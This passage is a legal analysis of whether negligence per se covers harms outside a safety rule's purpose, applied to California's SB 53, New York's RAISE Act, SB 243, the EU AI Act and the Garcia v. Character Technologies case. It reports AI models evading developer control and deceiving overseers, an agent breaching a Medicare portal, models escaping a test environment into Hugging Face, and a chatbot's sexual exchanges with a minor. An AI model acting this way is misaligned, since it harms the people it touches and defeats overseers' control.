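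Porat supposes that railings cost 80 and reduce expected harm by 60 for disabled employees and by 30 for able-bodied employees. Neither benefit alone justifies the cost, but together they total 90, so the railings are worth installing. The danger to able-bodied employees is a background risk, one that the precaution also reduces but that would not justify requiring it. An employer interested only in money will decide whether to install the railings based on who can sue.

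| Who can recover damages | Expected damages without railings | Cost of railings | Cheaper for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled employees only | 60 | 80 | No railings |
| All employees | 90 | 80 | Railings |
| Disabled employees only, if their risk is 100 | 100 | 80 | Railings |

In the first row, the employer leaves the stairs as they are and compensates disabled employees who fall. Compensation is a poor substitute for not being hurt, and the statute was meant to prevent falls. A limit that seems to affect only able-bodied employees therefore leaves disabled employees unprotected as well.

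As the last row shows, the problem arises only if the precaution costs more than the harm the employer must pay for and less than all the harm it would prevent. Porat replies that courts seldom know the numbers, so it is better to impose liability for both kinds of risk in every case. He also argues that the legislature may have required railings only because it counted both groups. He compares this to a law requiring a trained first-aider in any workplace with more than 100 employees. The duty begins when the employer hires the 101st person, but nobody would say that it protects only that person.

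Porat therefore claims to accept the theory behind the limit and to reject only how courts apply it. He thinks they notice the unusual danger that prompted a rule and overlook the ordinary dangers that also helped justify it. Courts have sometimes disagreed about this on similar facts. In 1950 a Georgia court held that a school-zone speed limit did not protect a thirty-five-year-old woman with no connection to the school. Three years later the same court held that such limits protect everyone on the road in the zone, and allowed a trolley passenger's claim. Porat prefers the later decision because slower traffic makes everyone safer, and that combined benefit may have justified the lower limit.

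His reading of legislative purpose is plausible for railings and speed limits, but it does not fit *Gorris*. The Privy Council's powers covered only disease, so it could not properly have counted drowning among its reasons for requiring the pens. The separate argument about incentives might still apply. If the pens cost more than the expected losses from disease but less than those from disease and storms combined, a shipowner liable only for disease would leave them out.

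### Porat's concessions

Under Porat's proposal, a person is liable for a harm that compliance would have prevented only if the harm was foreseeable and the breach raised the risk of it. He explains the second requirement with another calculation. Suppose a precaution costs 80 and reduces expected harm by 30, but leaves a further 60 of expected harm unchanged. If omitting the precaution made a person liable for all the harm, they would spend 80 to avoid expected damages of 90, even though the precaution prevents only 30 of harm.

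He also accepts that a legislature may limit liability deliberately. It might require railings for employees and decide that employers need not pay visitors who fall, perhaps because it thinks the breach is not serious enough to justify unlimited liability. He therefore treats a breach as a strong initial case for liability that other evidence of the legislature's wishes can defeat. His argument also does not apply to precautions that employers provide person by person. If a law requires safety equipment for employees, letting visitors sue for lack of equipment does nothing to protect the employees.

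Porat thinks many decisions that seem to support the limit are instead right because the breach did not raise the risk. In *Coughlin v. Peters* (Connecticut, 1965), an owner had left a car parked for longer than the ten hours the law allowed. The claimant said the car had blocked the view of both a child and the driver who hit and killed the child. The court held that the parking law did not exist for the child's benefit. Porat points out that an owner who obeyed the law would have parked somewhere else and blocked a different view, and another car might have taken the same space.

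Porat is less certain about *Storke v. St. Johnsbury Trucking Co.* (1971), in which a car crossed into the opposite lane and hit a truck. The claimant argued that a law about slow vehicles required the truck to keep to the right. The court rejected the claim because the law was meant to help traffic behind the truck. Porat doubts that keeping right makes head-on collisions less likely, but if it does, he thinks the claim should have succeeded.

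Porat's explanation is weakest for *Rauh v. Jensen* (Montana, 1973), in which a motorcyclist swerved to avoid one car and hit another that was illegally parked by a fire hydrant. Porat says parking near a hydrant does not make such collisions more likely than parking anywhere else. But Fennell observes that people usually park by hydrants because the street is full. A driver who obeyed the law would probably have had to leave the street, so the illegal parking put one more car in the way and slightly raised the risk of a collision. To deny liability in *Rauh*, a court therefore needs a reason other than that the violation did not raise the risk.

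### Paying instead of taking care

The employer in Porat's example treats damages as a price and compares it with the cost of railings. In a later article, Porat argued more broadly that courts should count the same harms when they decide how much care a person owes and when they award damages. Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, accepts only part of this. He argues that a court should not award damages for a harm outside the defendant's duty, but may value a harm inside the duty differently when it sets the level of care and when it awards damages.

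Geistfeld's main example is death. People must take care not to kill others, and the value of life affects how much care is reasonable. Yet most American law does not award damages for the pleasures the dead person would have enjoyed. Geistfeld thinks this difference makes sense because money cannot repair a death or fully repair a serious injury. The main duty is to take care, and compensation is a second-best remedy when someone fails, so a person has no right to pay damages instead of taking care. Someone who deliberately disregards others' safety and plans to pay for the results may face punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish and deter, or even prosecution for criminal negligence.

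This is a good answer to Porat if the employer has compared the costs. An employer who knows that the law requires railings but leaves them off because paying for injuries is cheaper is acting in bad faith, and the threat of punitive damages could make installing the railings cheaper. The employer would then have a reason to protect disabled employees even if able-bodied employees could not sue.

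Geistfeld's argument is less helpful if the employer never got round to installing the safeguards. Many breaches result from neglect or tight budgets, and a claimant may be unable to prove that anyone decided to pay for injuries instead of complying. In those cases, the damages an employer expects to pay may still affect how seriously it takes the rule. The argument also leaves open which harms belong within the duty, the issue in *Gorris*. But it does show that Porat's numbers leave out part of the law's response to a breach. Inspections and fines can also add to the pressure to comply.

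### The gun and the paperweight

Fennell accepts much of Porat's argument but questions his assumption that an extra benefit from a precaution comes free. She imagines an accountant, Duncan, who uses a loaded gun as a paperweight. His client Petra accidentally knocks it off the desk, and it breaks two of her toes without firing. A legal rule makes it negligent to leave a loaded gun out in a workplace, and putting the gun away would have prevented Petra's injury.

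Putting the gun away reduces the risk of a shooting and the risk of a heavy object falling on someone. Fennell treats these as two services that one precaution provides. They share some burdens, such as the effort of putting the gun away and the drawer space it takes up. Each also has its own burden: preventing a shooting makes the gun harder to use lawfully, and removing a heavy object from the desk lets papers blow about. To decide whether Duncan should pay for the toes, Fennell sets aside the shared burdens and asks whether protection from heavy objects justifies its own burden.

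She borrows this method from business accounting. A company can sensibly sell a product that does not cover its share of the factory's cost, as long as each sale brings in more than the extra cost of making the product. If each sale brings in less, the product reduces the company's profit, even if the business as a whole makes money. Similarly, a small safety benefit can help justify a precaution without being enough to justify it alone. But if providing that benefit adds more burden than the benefit is worth, the precaution's other benefits must justify it.

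Duncan's case seems to be of this second kind. People are allowed to keep ordinary paperweights on their desks, which suggests that the convenience is worth the small danger to toes. If so, only the danger of shooting justifies the rule against loaded guns, and Petra loses. Fennell reaches the same result as the Restatement, but she does so by weighing the convenience of heavy objects against their danger rather than by asking what lawmakers intended.

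The method's answer for Porat's railings depends on their continuing costs. Fennell imagines an $800 railing and 100 people, half in a high-risk group A and half in a lower-risk group B. In one version, the railing reduces expected harm by $13 for each member of group A and $5 for each member of group B. The total benefit is $900, so the railing is worth building, but neither group's benefit would justify it alone. Porat is right about this version, and both groups should be able to sue.

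In the other version, the railing also blocks people's view and spreads viruses when they touch it, which costs each person $6. It now saves each member of group A $25 but still saves each member of group B only $5.

| | Benefit per person | Continuing cost per person | Net effect on 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $25 | $6 | +$950 |
| Group B | $5 | $6 | −$50 |

The total gain is still $900, more than the $800 price. But members of group B are on average slightly worse off with the railing. If one of them falls and sues, they are complaining that the employer failed to provide something likely to do their group more harm than good. Fennell thinks the employer has not wronged that person, even though a railing would have prevented the fall.

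Porat's problem also disappears in this version. Without a railing, the employer expects to pay group A $1,250, which is more than the railing's $800 price, so it builds the railing even if group B cannot sue. This is true whatever the numbers, because if a railing is worth building despite being a net burden on group B, its benefits to group A must be greater than its price. Liability to group A alone is therefore enough. This assumes that the people who use the stairs bear the continuing costs. If the employer bears them, it may again find it cheaper to pay damages. Fennell accepts that narrower liability can weaken the incentive to comply in practice, but thinks fines are a better remedy than damages for unrelated harms.

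She also worries that the threat of liability for every lost side benefit could make people too cautious. Because people are often unsure whether a rule applies to them, they could take precautions that leave others worse off. Such liability might also discourage better precautions, such as a railing that appears only when a disabled person needs it, because able-bodied people could sue whenever it was out of reach.

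The method depends on evidence that courts may not have. Fennell often infers that a benefit is not worth its cost from the fact that the law does not require it elsewhere. This inference is reasonable for paperweights, which are familiar and plainly useful, but much weaker for the sheep. She notes that the law apparently did not require pens for other cargo at risk of going overboard, but lawmakers may never have considered the question. Pens might make sheep harder to look after or stress them, and without facts about their health and survival, Fennell does not claim to know whether protecting them from the sea was worthwhile.

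Her approach also brings back the problem of description. Railings might burden able-bodied employees as a group but benefit the clumsy ones among them. If claimants could define the group after an accident, each could choose one that would have benefited. Fennell would use the rule's own broad categories, such as employees with and without disabilities. This makes the method easier to use, but some people lose because of what is true of others on average.

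Fennell suggests that courts deal with the uncertainty by starting with the protective-purpose limit but letting the claimant show that the harm was one of the risks that could plausibly have helped to justify the precaution. The defendant could then show that reducing this risk would have cost at least as much as it saved, leaving aside the shared costs. In *Gorris*, the sheep's owner could have pointed to the risk of losing loose animals in a storm, and Scott would have needed evidence that penned sheep did worse overall. A developer that left off a weapons monitor would need evidence that blocking medical answers does users at least as much harm as it prevents.

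## Which harms are current AI safety rules written to prevent?

Real AI laws are less direct than the hypothetical law requiring a weapons monitor. California's and New York's statutes on the most powerful models let each developer choose its own safeguards, then require it to follow them. A court would have to read the statute together with the developer's plan to determine which harm a safeguard was meant to prevent. Laws on chatbots are more specific about the harm, and European law leaves part of its list of harms open.

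| Rule | Harm named | Size threshold | Main precautions | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Disasters involving weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model, or a model evading control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | State Attorney General |
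| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The same | The same | The same, with a shorter deadline for reports | State Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| California SB 243 (in force) | Suicide and self-harm; sexual content shown to known minors | None | Keep a protocol for users in crisis; give known minors reminders to take a break | People injured by a violation |
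| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | A significant impact on the EU market, with no set number of victims | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | European Commission, through its AI Office |

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" by both size and kind of event. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute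 to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
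- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many incidents, however large the total. If a model's bad financial advice cost a million people $2,000 each in separate conversations, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no one incident would come near the threshold. Bad advice is also not on the list of events. The case of the user who took an overdose on a model's advice is excluded for the same reasons.

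The answer is less clear when a listed event causes less harm than the threshold. Suppose a developer neglects a safeguard against chemical weapons, and an attacker uses its model to make a nerve agent that kills twelve people. That is well below the threshold of 50, but the statute defines a risk, and such an attack could have killed hundreds. On that reading, the twelve deaths are the kind of harm SB 53 is meant to prevent. The developer would reply that legislators chose the threshold to leave smaller attacks to other laws. The first reading fits the definition better, because a risk is just as large when the actual harm turns out to be small. But the threshold must also have some effect, and the statute does not specify whether it limits the harms the rule is meant to prevent or only the dangers a developer must plan for.

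New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments that brought the act into line with California's law.

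New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of those amendments, still differs from California's law in some ways. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, while California's stays at $1 million per violation. New York's new office can also add reporting requirements that are consistent with the statute's "underlying purpose", a limit much like the one on the Privy Council in *Gorris v Scott*.

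### How California narrowed SB 53

The legislative history of SB 53 gives a court more evidence of the law's purpose than judges had in many of the older cases. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing two days before the end of that year's session, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to take reasonable measures against critical harm. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts to propose a different approach.

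The committee discussed many more dangers than the bill covers, including deepfake pornography, financial scams, disinformation, biased or false answers, lost jobs, invasions of privacy and damage to the environment. It noted that several of these had already happened, and it described widespread harm from malicious users and loss of human control as less established. The bill nevertheless concentrates on those last two. The experts had advised lawmakers to look at marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee said that each event in the bill's definition would once have required expert knowledge.

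Late amendments narrowed the bill further. Lawmakers dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes affected how strictly the state would supervise developers and had little to do with which harms the bill was meant to prevent. Other amendments bear directly on that purpose. They added the exemption for publicly available information and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

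Under the final text of SB 53, theft of a model's weights or tampering with them is a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. The term also covers any harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls counts too, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also includes theft or tampering that damages only property.

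A developer could use this history to argue that legislators considered ordinary harms and left them out. The history is good evidence against reading SB 53 as a law about AI harm in general. It is weaker evidence of what legislators thought important, because the committee says the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. Hurd and Moore's doubts about shared legislative purpose apply especially to a compromise like this.

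The Legislature's findings also support both a narrow and a broad reading. One finding names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Another says that standard reporting is needed to ensure "protection of the public", and the statute requires courts to interpret it liberally. A claimant would quote the second finding, but it is too general to show which harms the law covers, so the first finding's list of dangers is better evidence.

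### When a company's promise becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but it prescribes no particular safeguard. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the mitigations applied in response, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

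Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the law required them. Each links stronger safeguards to particular capabilities:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. It also deals with models that could automate AI research.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and the ability of AI to improve itself. OpenAI removed persuasion, which its first version had tracked.
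- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations on a large scale.

Suppose one of these companies promises in its framework to run a monitor for biological weapons and then switches it off. Before SB 53 took effect, it would have broken a public promise, and perhaps misled its customers, but no California statute would have required the monitor. Now a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty, which only the Attorney General can seek. New York will have the same rule from January 2027. (Whether an injured person can rely on the breach in a private lawsuit is a separate question.)

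Under this kind of rule, a developer that leaves out a monitor breaks the law only if it had promised to run it. A detailed framework therefore exposes a company to more penalties than a vague one. A company can withdraw a promise as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The state can penalize false or misleading statements about compliance, though not those made reasonably and in good faith.

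It is also unclear whether the developer's purpose or the legislature's counts. Google DeepMind may have included manipulation in its framework because it considers manipulation dangerous, but manipulation by itself is not among the events in SB 53. The statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. If Google DeepMind broke a promise that concerned only manipulation, it could argue that the promise was never legally part of its framework, even though it appeared in the same document. The Attorney General could answer that the company must comply with the framework it published. The statutory definition favors the company's reading, under which the framework sets out the precautions but the statute still determines which harms they are meant to prevent.

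### Europe's partly open list

The EU AI Act covers a wider range of harms. It applies special duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's preamble lists examples including major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal or discriminatory content.

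Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must then look for others, in roughly these steps:

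1. List risks the model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, using information about the model, similar models and past incidents.
2. Examine the features of each risk, such as how fast it could spread, how many people it could reach and whether anyone could reverse the damage.
3. Decide which of them are systemic, and describe scenarios in which they could happen.

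The signatory must then assess and reduce both the risks it has identified and the four named ones. Dangerous medical advice could therefore become a covered risk in Europe. A provider whose model answers health questions for hundreds of millions of people might conclude that a repeated dosing error would harm public health on a large scale. One overdose would not be enough to show this, and the provider would also have to connect the danger to the model's advanced capabilities. But the provider could record in its own risk assessment that it adopted a safeguard partly to prevent such errors. An American court would seldom have such direct evidence of a weapons monitor's purpose.

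Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can use it to show compliance with the Act, and a company that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. A promise under the Code differs from a framework under SB 53 because the underlying duty comes from Article 55, whether or not the company has promised anything.

### Chatbots and their users

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) prohibits operators from letting these chatbots talk to users without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This requirement protects users of any age, and it covers even a single injury because the law has no threshold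 like the one in SB 53.

Other duties apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor. The operator must then tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. An earlier draft described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required regular reminders for all users. Legislators dropped that requirement, but an operator must still tell users of any age that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.

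Each duty has a different purpose, even though they all appear in one short statute. An operator without a suicide protocol has broken the law, but if its chatbot encourages a user to attack someone else, the victim's injury is not the harm the protocol is meant to prevent. Self-harm and attacks on others are more closely related than sheep disease and storms, because both can involve a chatbot encouraging violence. A court would have to decide whether the protocol's purpose was to prevent self-harm or, more broadly, to stop chatbots from making vulnerable people dangerous. The repeated references to suicide and crisis services support the narrower reading.

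On September 10, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors with broader ones. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its duties begin that July. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

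*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a law that covers more than suicide. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows children to use it must assess the risks of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination, and say what it has done to reduce them. The law separately requires a crisis protocol for suicide and self-harm. If an operator skips the risk assessment and its chatbot talks a child into giving away money, the child's loss is one of the harms the operator was required to assess. But if the operator's only failure was to have no crisis protocol, the same loss is probably outside the purpose of the rule it broke.

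A court that looked only at the death behind Adam's Law would make the mistake Porat criticized and get the law's purpose wrong.

Other recent California laws each address a particular danger. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarizes several that Newsom signed on September 30. One requires gene synthesis companies, which make genetic material to order, to verify their customers and check what they ship. It addresses some of the same biological dangers as SB 53 but applies to a different kind of business. Others stop employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline workers, require developers of clinical tools to take reasonable steps against bias, and prohibit people from removing digital watermarks.

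Congress might replace some of these state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that went further. It would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. Under Geistfeld's approach, a general duty of care could remove the protective-purpose limit for everyone to whom developers owed that duty.

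### Two incidents from 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian magazine Information Age reported in November that the government did not learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor.

The breach resembles one of the events in SB 53, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, although the statute does not define "cyberattack". Its minor effects fall far short of the size threshold. They also make it unlikely that OpenAI had to report the breach to California as a critical safety incident, since the reported facts do not suggest death, injury or deception of the developer. SB 53's reporting deadline therefore probably did not shorten the months-long delay before the government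 found out.

The duty to follow a framework, by contrast, does not depend on how much harm results. OpenAI's framework covers cybersecurity. If the company had failed to apply a cybersecurity safeguard it promised, California could seek a penalty even though the breach did little damage. There is no public finding that it did fail. SB 243 does not apply because the agent was not talking to a user about self-harm. In Europe, cyberattacks are among the Code's four named risks, and signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. It is less clear whether that duty covers a breach with minor effects in Australia, because the Act addresses risks to the EU.

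In the other incident, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This fits SB 53's description of a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 also requires the framework to address the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use, so OpenAI had to plan for something close to this. But loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the models deceived OpenAI to escape, OpenAI might have had to report the deception, unless the test was designed to provoke deception rather than to measure some other ability.

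The RAISE Act was not yet in force when either incident occurred. If it had been, its definitions would have led to the same conclusions, but any reportable incident would have had a shorter reporting deadline. The chatbot laws do not cover the escape. The EU Code lists loss of control as a risk, but whether Article 55 applied depends partly on whether OpenAI had released the models in the EU or intended to.

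Hugging Face may have had to pay to investigate and repair its systems. An intrusion by a model outside its developer's control is the kind of event California's legislators had in mind, and the repair costs might count as property damage. If SB 53's $1 billion threshold only defines the dangers a developer must plan for, a much smaller loss can still be within the statute's purpose. But Hugging Face's loss is outside that purpose if the threshold also limits the harms the statute is meant to prevent.

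## What can someone harmed in another way recover in the United States?

A person who suffers a loss because an AI developer broke a safety rule can seek money from a US court in several ways, and the rule's purpose matters to only some of them. It matters most under negligence per se. In California that doctrine rests on section 669 of the California Evidence Code, under which a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four conditions hold:

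1. The defendant broke a statute, a local ordinance or an agency's regulation.
2. The breach was a proximate cause of someone's death, an injury or damage to property.
3. The harm came from an "occurrence of the nature" that lawmakers designed the rule to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the class of people the law exists to protect.

Juries normally decide the first two questions and judges the last two. A judge who finds that lawmakers meant to prevent a different kind of occurrence can therefore rule out the presumption, even if the jury thinks the violation caused the harm. If all four conditions hold, the defendant can still rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law might have done. A developer would have a good rebuttal if its monitor crashed and its engineers restored it within minutes, but not if it switched the monitor off to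 save money.

The word "occurrence" in the third condition is important. In a 2008 case, the California Supreme Court summarized the section more loosely, as covering a statute that protects people from "the type of injury sustained". Someone who takes an overdose on a model's advice and someone who survives a chemical attack may have much the same injury, since both were poisoned, but the occurrences are quite different. A developer would rely on the section's actual wording, probably correctly.

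California judges cannot drop this condition, because the legislature wrote it into a statute. They can only describe the occurrence more broadly. Geistfeld would drop the condition where a duty of care already exists, and Porat would drop it more generally.

The presumption, called negligence per se, changes who has to prove what in an ordinary negligence case. It is not a separate tort, as the California Court of Appeal explained in *Hull v. Safeway, Inc* (2007). A claimant who cannot use the presumption may still be able to prove carelessness without it.

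### Suing under the statute itself

A private right of action, by contrast, lets an injured person sue for the violation itself, without having to prove negligence. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give the public no such right and leave enforcement to officials.

An injured person may still be able to rely on a breach of SB 53 through section 669, which applies to statutes in general, including those that give nobody a right to sue. SB 53 also preserves the remedies that people have under other laws. A developer would argue that legislators chose public enforcement, and that a court would undo their choice if it let private claimants rely on the breach. But California's legislators can expressly close this route, as they did in the state's consumer privacy law, which provides that nobody may treat it as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no comparable clause,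 so the claimant seems to have the stronger argument.

A harder problem is that SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to developers. Breaking a promise in a framework meets the first condition. But in negligence per se, courts defer to the legislature's view of what care requires, and California's legislature never decided that any developer should run a weapons monitor; the company did. A judge could reasonably refuse to give a company's own plan the same deference, even if the injury were exactly the kind SB 53 is meant to prevent.

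SB 243, the chatbot law, creates a private right of action. Anyone who suffers an injury as a result of a violation can seek an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The provision doesn't restrict the kind of injury. In the earlier example, an operator has no suicide protocol and its chatbot encourages a user to attack a stranger. If the stranger can show that the protocol would have interrupted the conversation, the injury resulted from the violation. A court might still read the protective-purpose limit into the statute, as the judges in *Gorris v Scott* did with an order whose text had no such limit. But the stranger would have a better argument than under section 669, where the limit is explicit.

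### Claims that do not depend on the rule's purpose

Under CACI, California's standard civil jury instructions, jurors must still decide whether the defendant was negligent if the presumption does not apply. The user who took an overdose could therefore argue that a company whose model answers medical questions must take reasonable care to prevent dangerous answers. That argument does not depend on whether legislators were thinking only of weapons when they wrote the safety rule.

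The breach may still be useful as evidence. Under the Second Restatement, violating a law can be relevant to whether the defendant was careless, even if the court has not adopted that law as the standard of care. Some judges would exclude evidence of the violation where the law addressed another danger, for fear that jurors would punish the company for ignoring a weapons rule. But the facts behind the violation are harder to exclude. The company had a working monitor, knew how to run it and could afford to, which helps to show that a precaution was practical, whatever the monitor was built for.

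Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. A claimant can argue that an app without adequate safeguards is defective in design without relying on a statute. If the claimant does rely on the violation of a safety statute, then under the American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability, the violation makes the product defective only with respect to the risks the statute seeks to reduce.

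Public penalties don't require an injury. California can seek one under SB 53 even if the missing monitor affected no one, but none of the money goes to the user in hospital.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first well-known lawsuit over a chatbot and a suicide involved a possible mismatch between the statute and the harm. In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. He became strongly attached to chatbots based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. His mental health declined, and he died by suicide in February 2024, moments after messaging one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

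In the original complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), Garcia's lawyers, Matthew Bergman, Meetali Jain and colleagues, based the negligence per se claim on laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors, rather than on a law about suicide. They named Florida's Computer Pornography and Child Exploitation Prevention Act. They pleaded that the injuries were "the precise type of harms" these laws are meant to prevent, which they described as the solicitation, exploitation and other abuse of children. Eight paragraphs later, they listed the injuries they said the violations had caused, including emotional distress, medical expenses and death.

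In *deJesus v. Seaboard Coast Line Railroad* (1973), the Florida Supreme Court tied negligence per se to statutes that protect a particular class of people from a particular type of injury. Sewell plainly belonged to the class the Act protects, and sexual exploitation was plainly the kind of harm it addresses. Whether the Act also addresses suicide is much less clear, and the company could have contested this.

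The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) is Judge Anne Conway's order of May 21, 2025, on the defendants' motions to dismiss an amended complaint. By then the claim rested on one subsection of the Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally simulate sexual activity live over the internet while knowing, or having reason to know, that a child under 16 is watching. The company seems to have argued that the complaint described no simulated sexual activity, the only defense argument Conway mentioned on this claim. She pointed to several exchanges of a sexual nature, said both sides had offered only "conclusory statements" about whether these counted, and let the claim proceed. She did not discuss whether the Act's purpose extends to suicide.

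In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman, a law professor, complains that the court "breezes past" several difficulties with this claim. He doubts that the defendants had the state of mind the crime requires and that a text conversation can be simulated sex, and he asks how the constitutional protection of free speech applies. He does not mention the mismatch between sexual exploitation and suicide either.

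If the company had raised the mismatch, the answer should have depended on how the violation led to the death. If the sexual conversations caused a psychological injury that led to the suicide, the death would be a further consequence of a harm the Act does address, much like the fatal infection that followed a cut from a chipped milk bottle in *Koehler v. Waukesha Milk Co.* If the boy's emotional dependence on the chatbots would have led to his death even without the sexual content, the violation was not a but-for cause. The question is difficult if the sexual content kept him using the app and other conversations then drove him to suicide. The violation would then be a but-for cause, but the death would have resulted from a danger the Act does not address.

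A later filing shows how easily these possibilities can be confused. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, has court papers attached, including a brief from that September in which her lawyers opposed one founder's attempt to leave the case on jurisdictional grounds. They cited a message the boy sent minutes before he died as powerful evidence that his interactions with the app caused his death. The message may well support that conclusion about the app as a whole, but it would not by itself show that the sexual content was responsible, which a claim based on this Act requires. The lawyers did not need to separate the effect of the sexual content from that of the whole app in a dispute over jurisdiction, but a jury would have had to do so.

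Garcia's other claims did not face this problem. Against the ordinary negligence claim, the defendants argued that they had no special relationship with the boy that could create a duty. Conway found no authority for treating a company's control over its app like a hospital's control over a patient. But she held that the complaint adequately alleged a duty, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk of harm by releasing the app and could control that risk. On Geistfeld's view, such a duty would also have removed the protective-purpose limit from the claim based on the Act.

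To rule on the product liability claims, Conway had to decide whether an app is a product. Courts generally do not treat ideas, information or words as products. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages or to let them exclude indecent content, and not from ideas expressed within it. Goldman thinks this line is illusory, since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection has some force, but the user who took an overdose can still rely on the distinction when pleading the case. A claim about the wrong dose alone would probably fail, because a dose is information. The user can instead base the claim on the decision to release the model without a monitor, which is a design choice.

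The order did not finally settle any of these questions, because Conway was deciding only whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support her claims. She also declined to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is protected speech, and that defense could defeat all of these claims in a later case.

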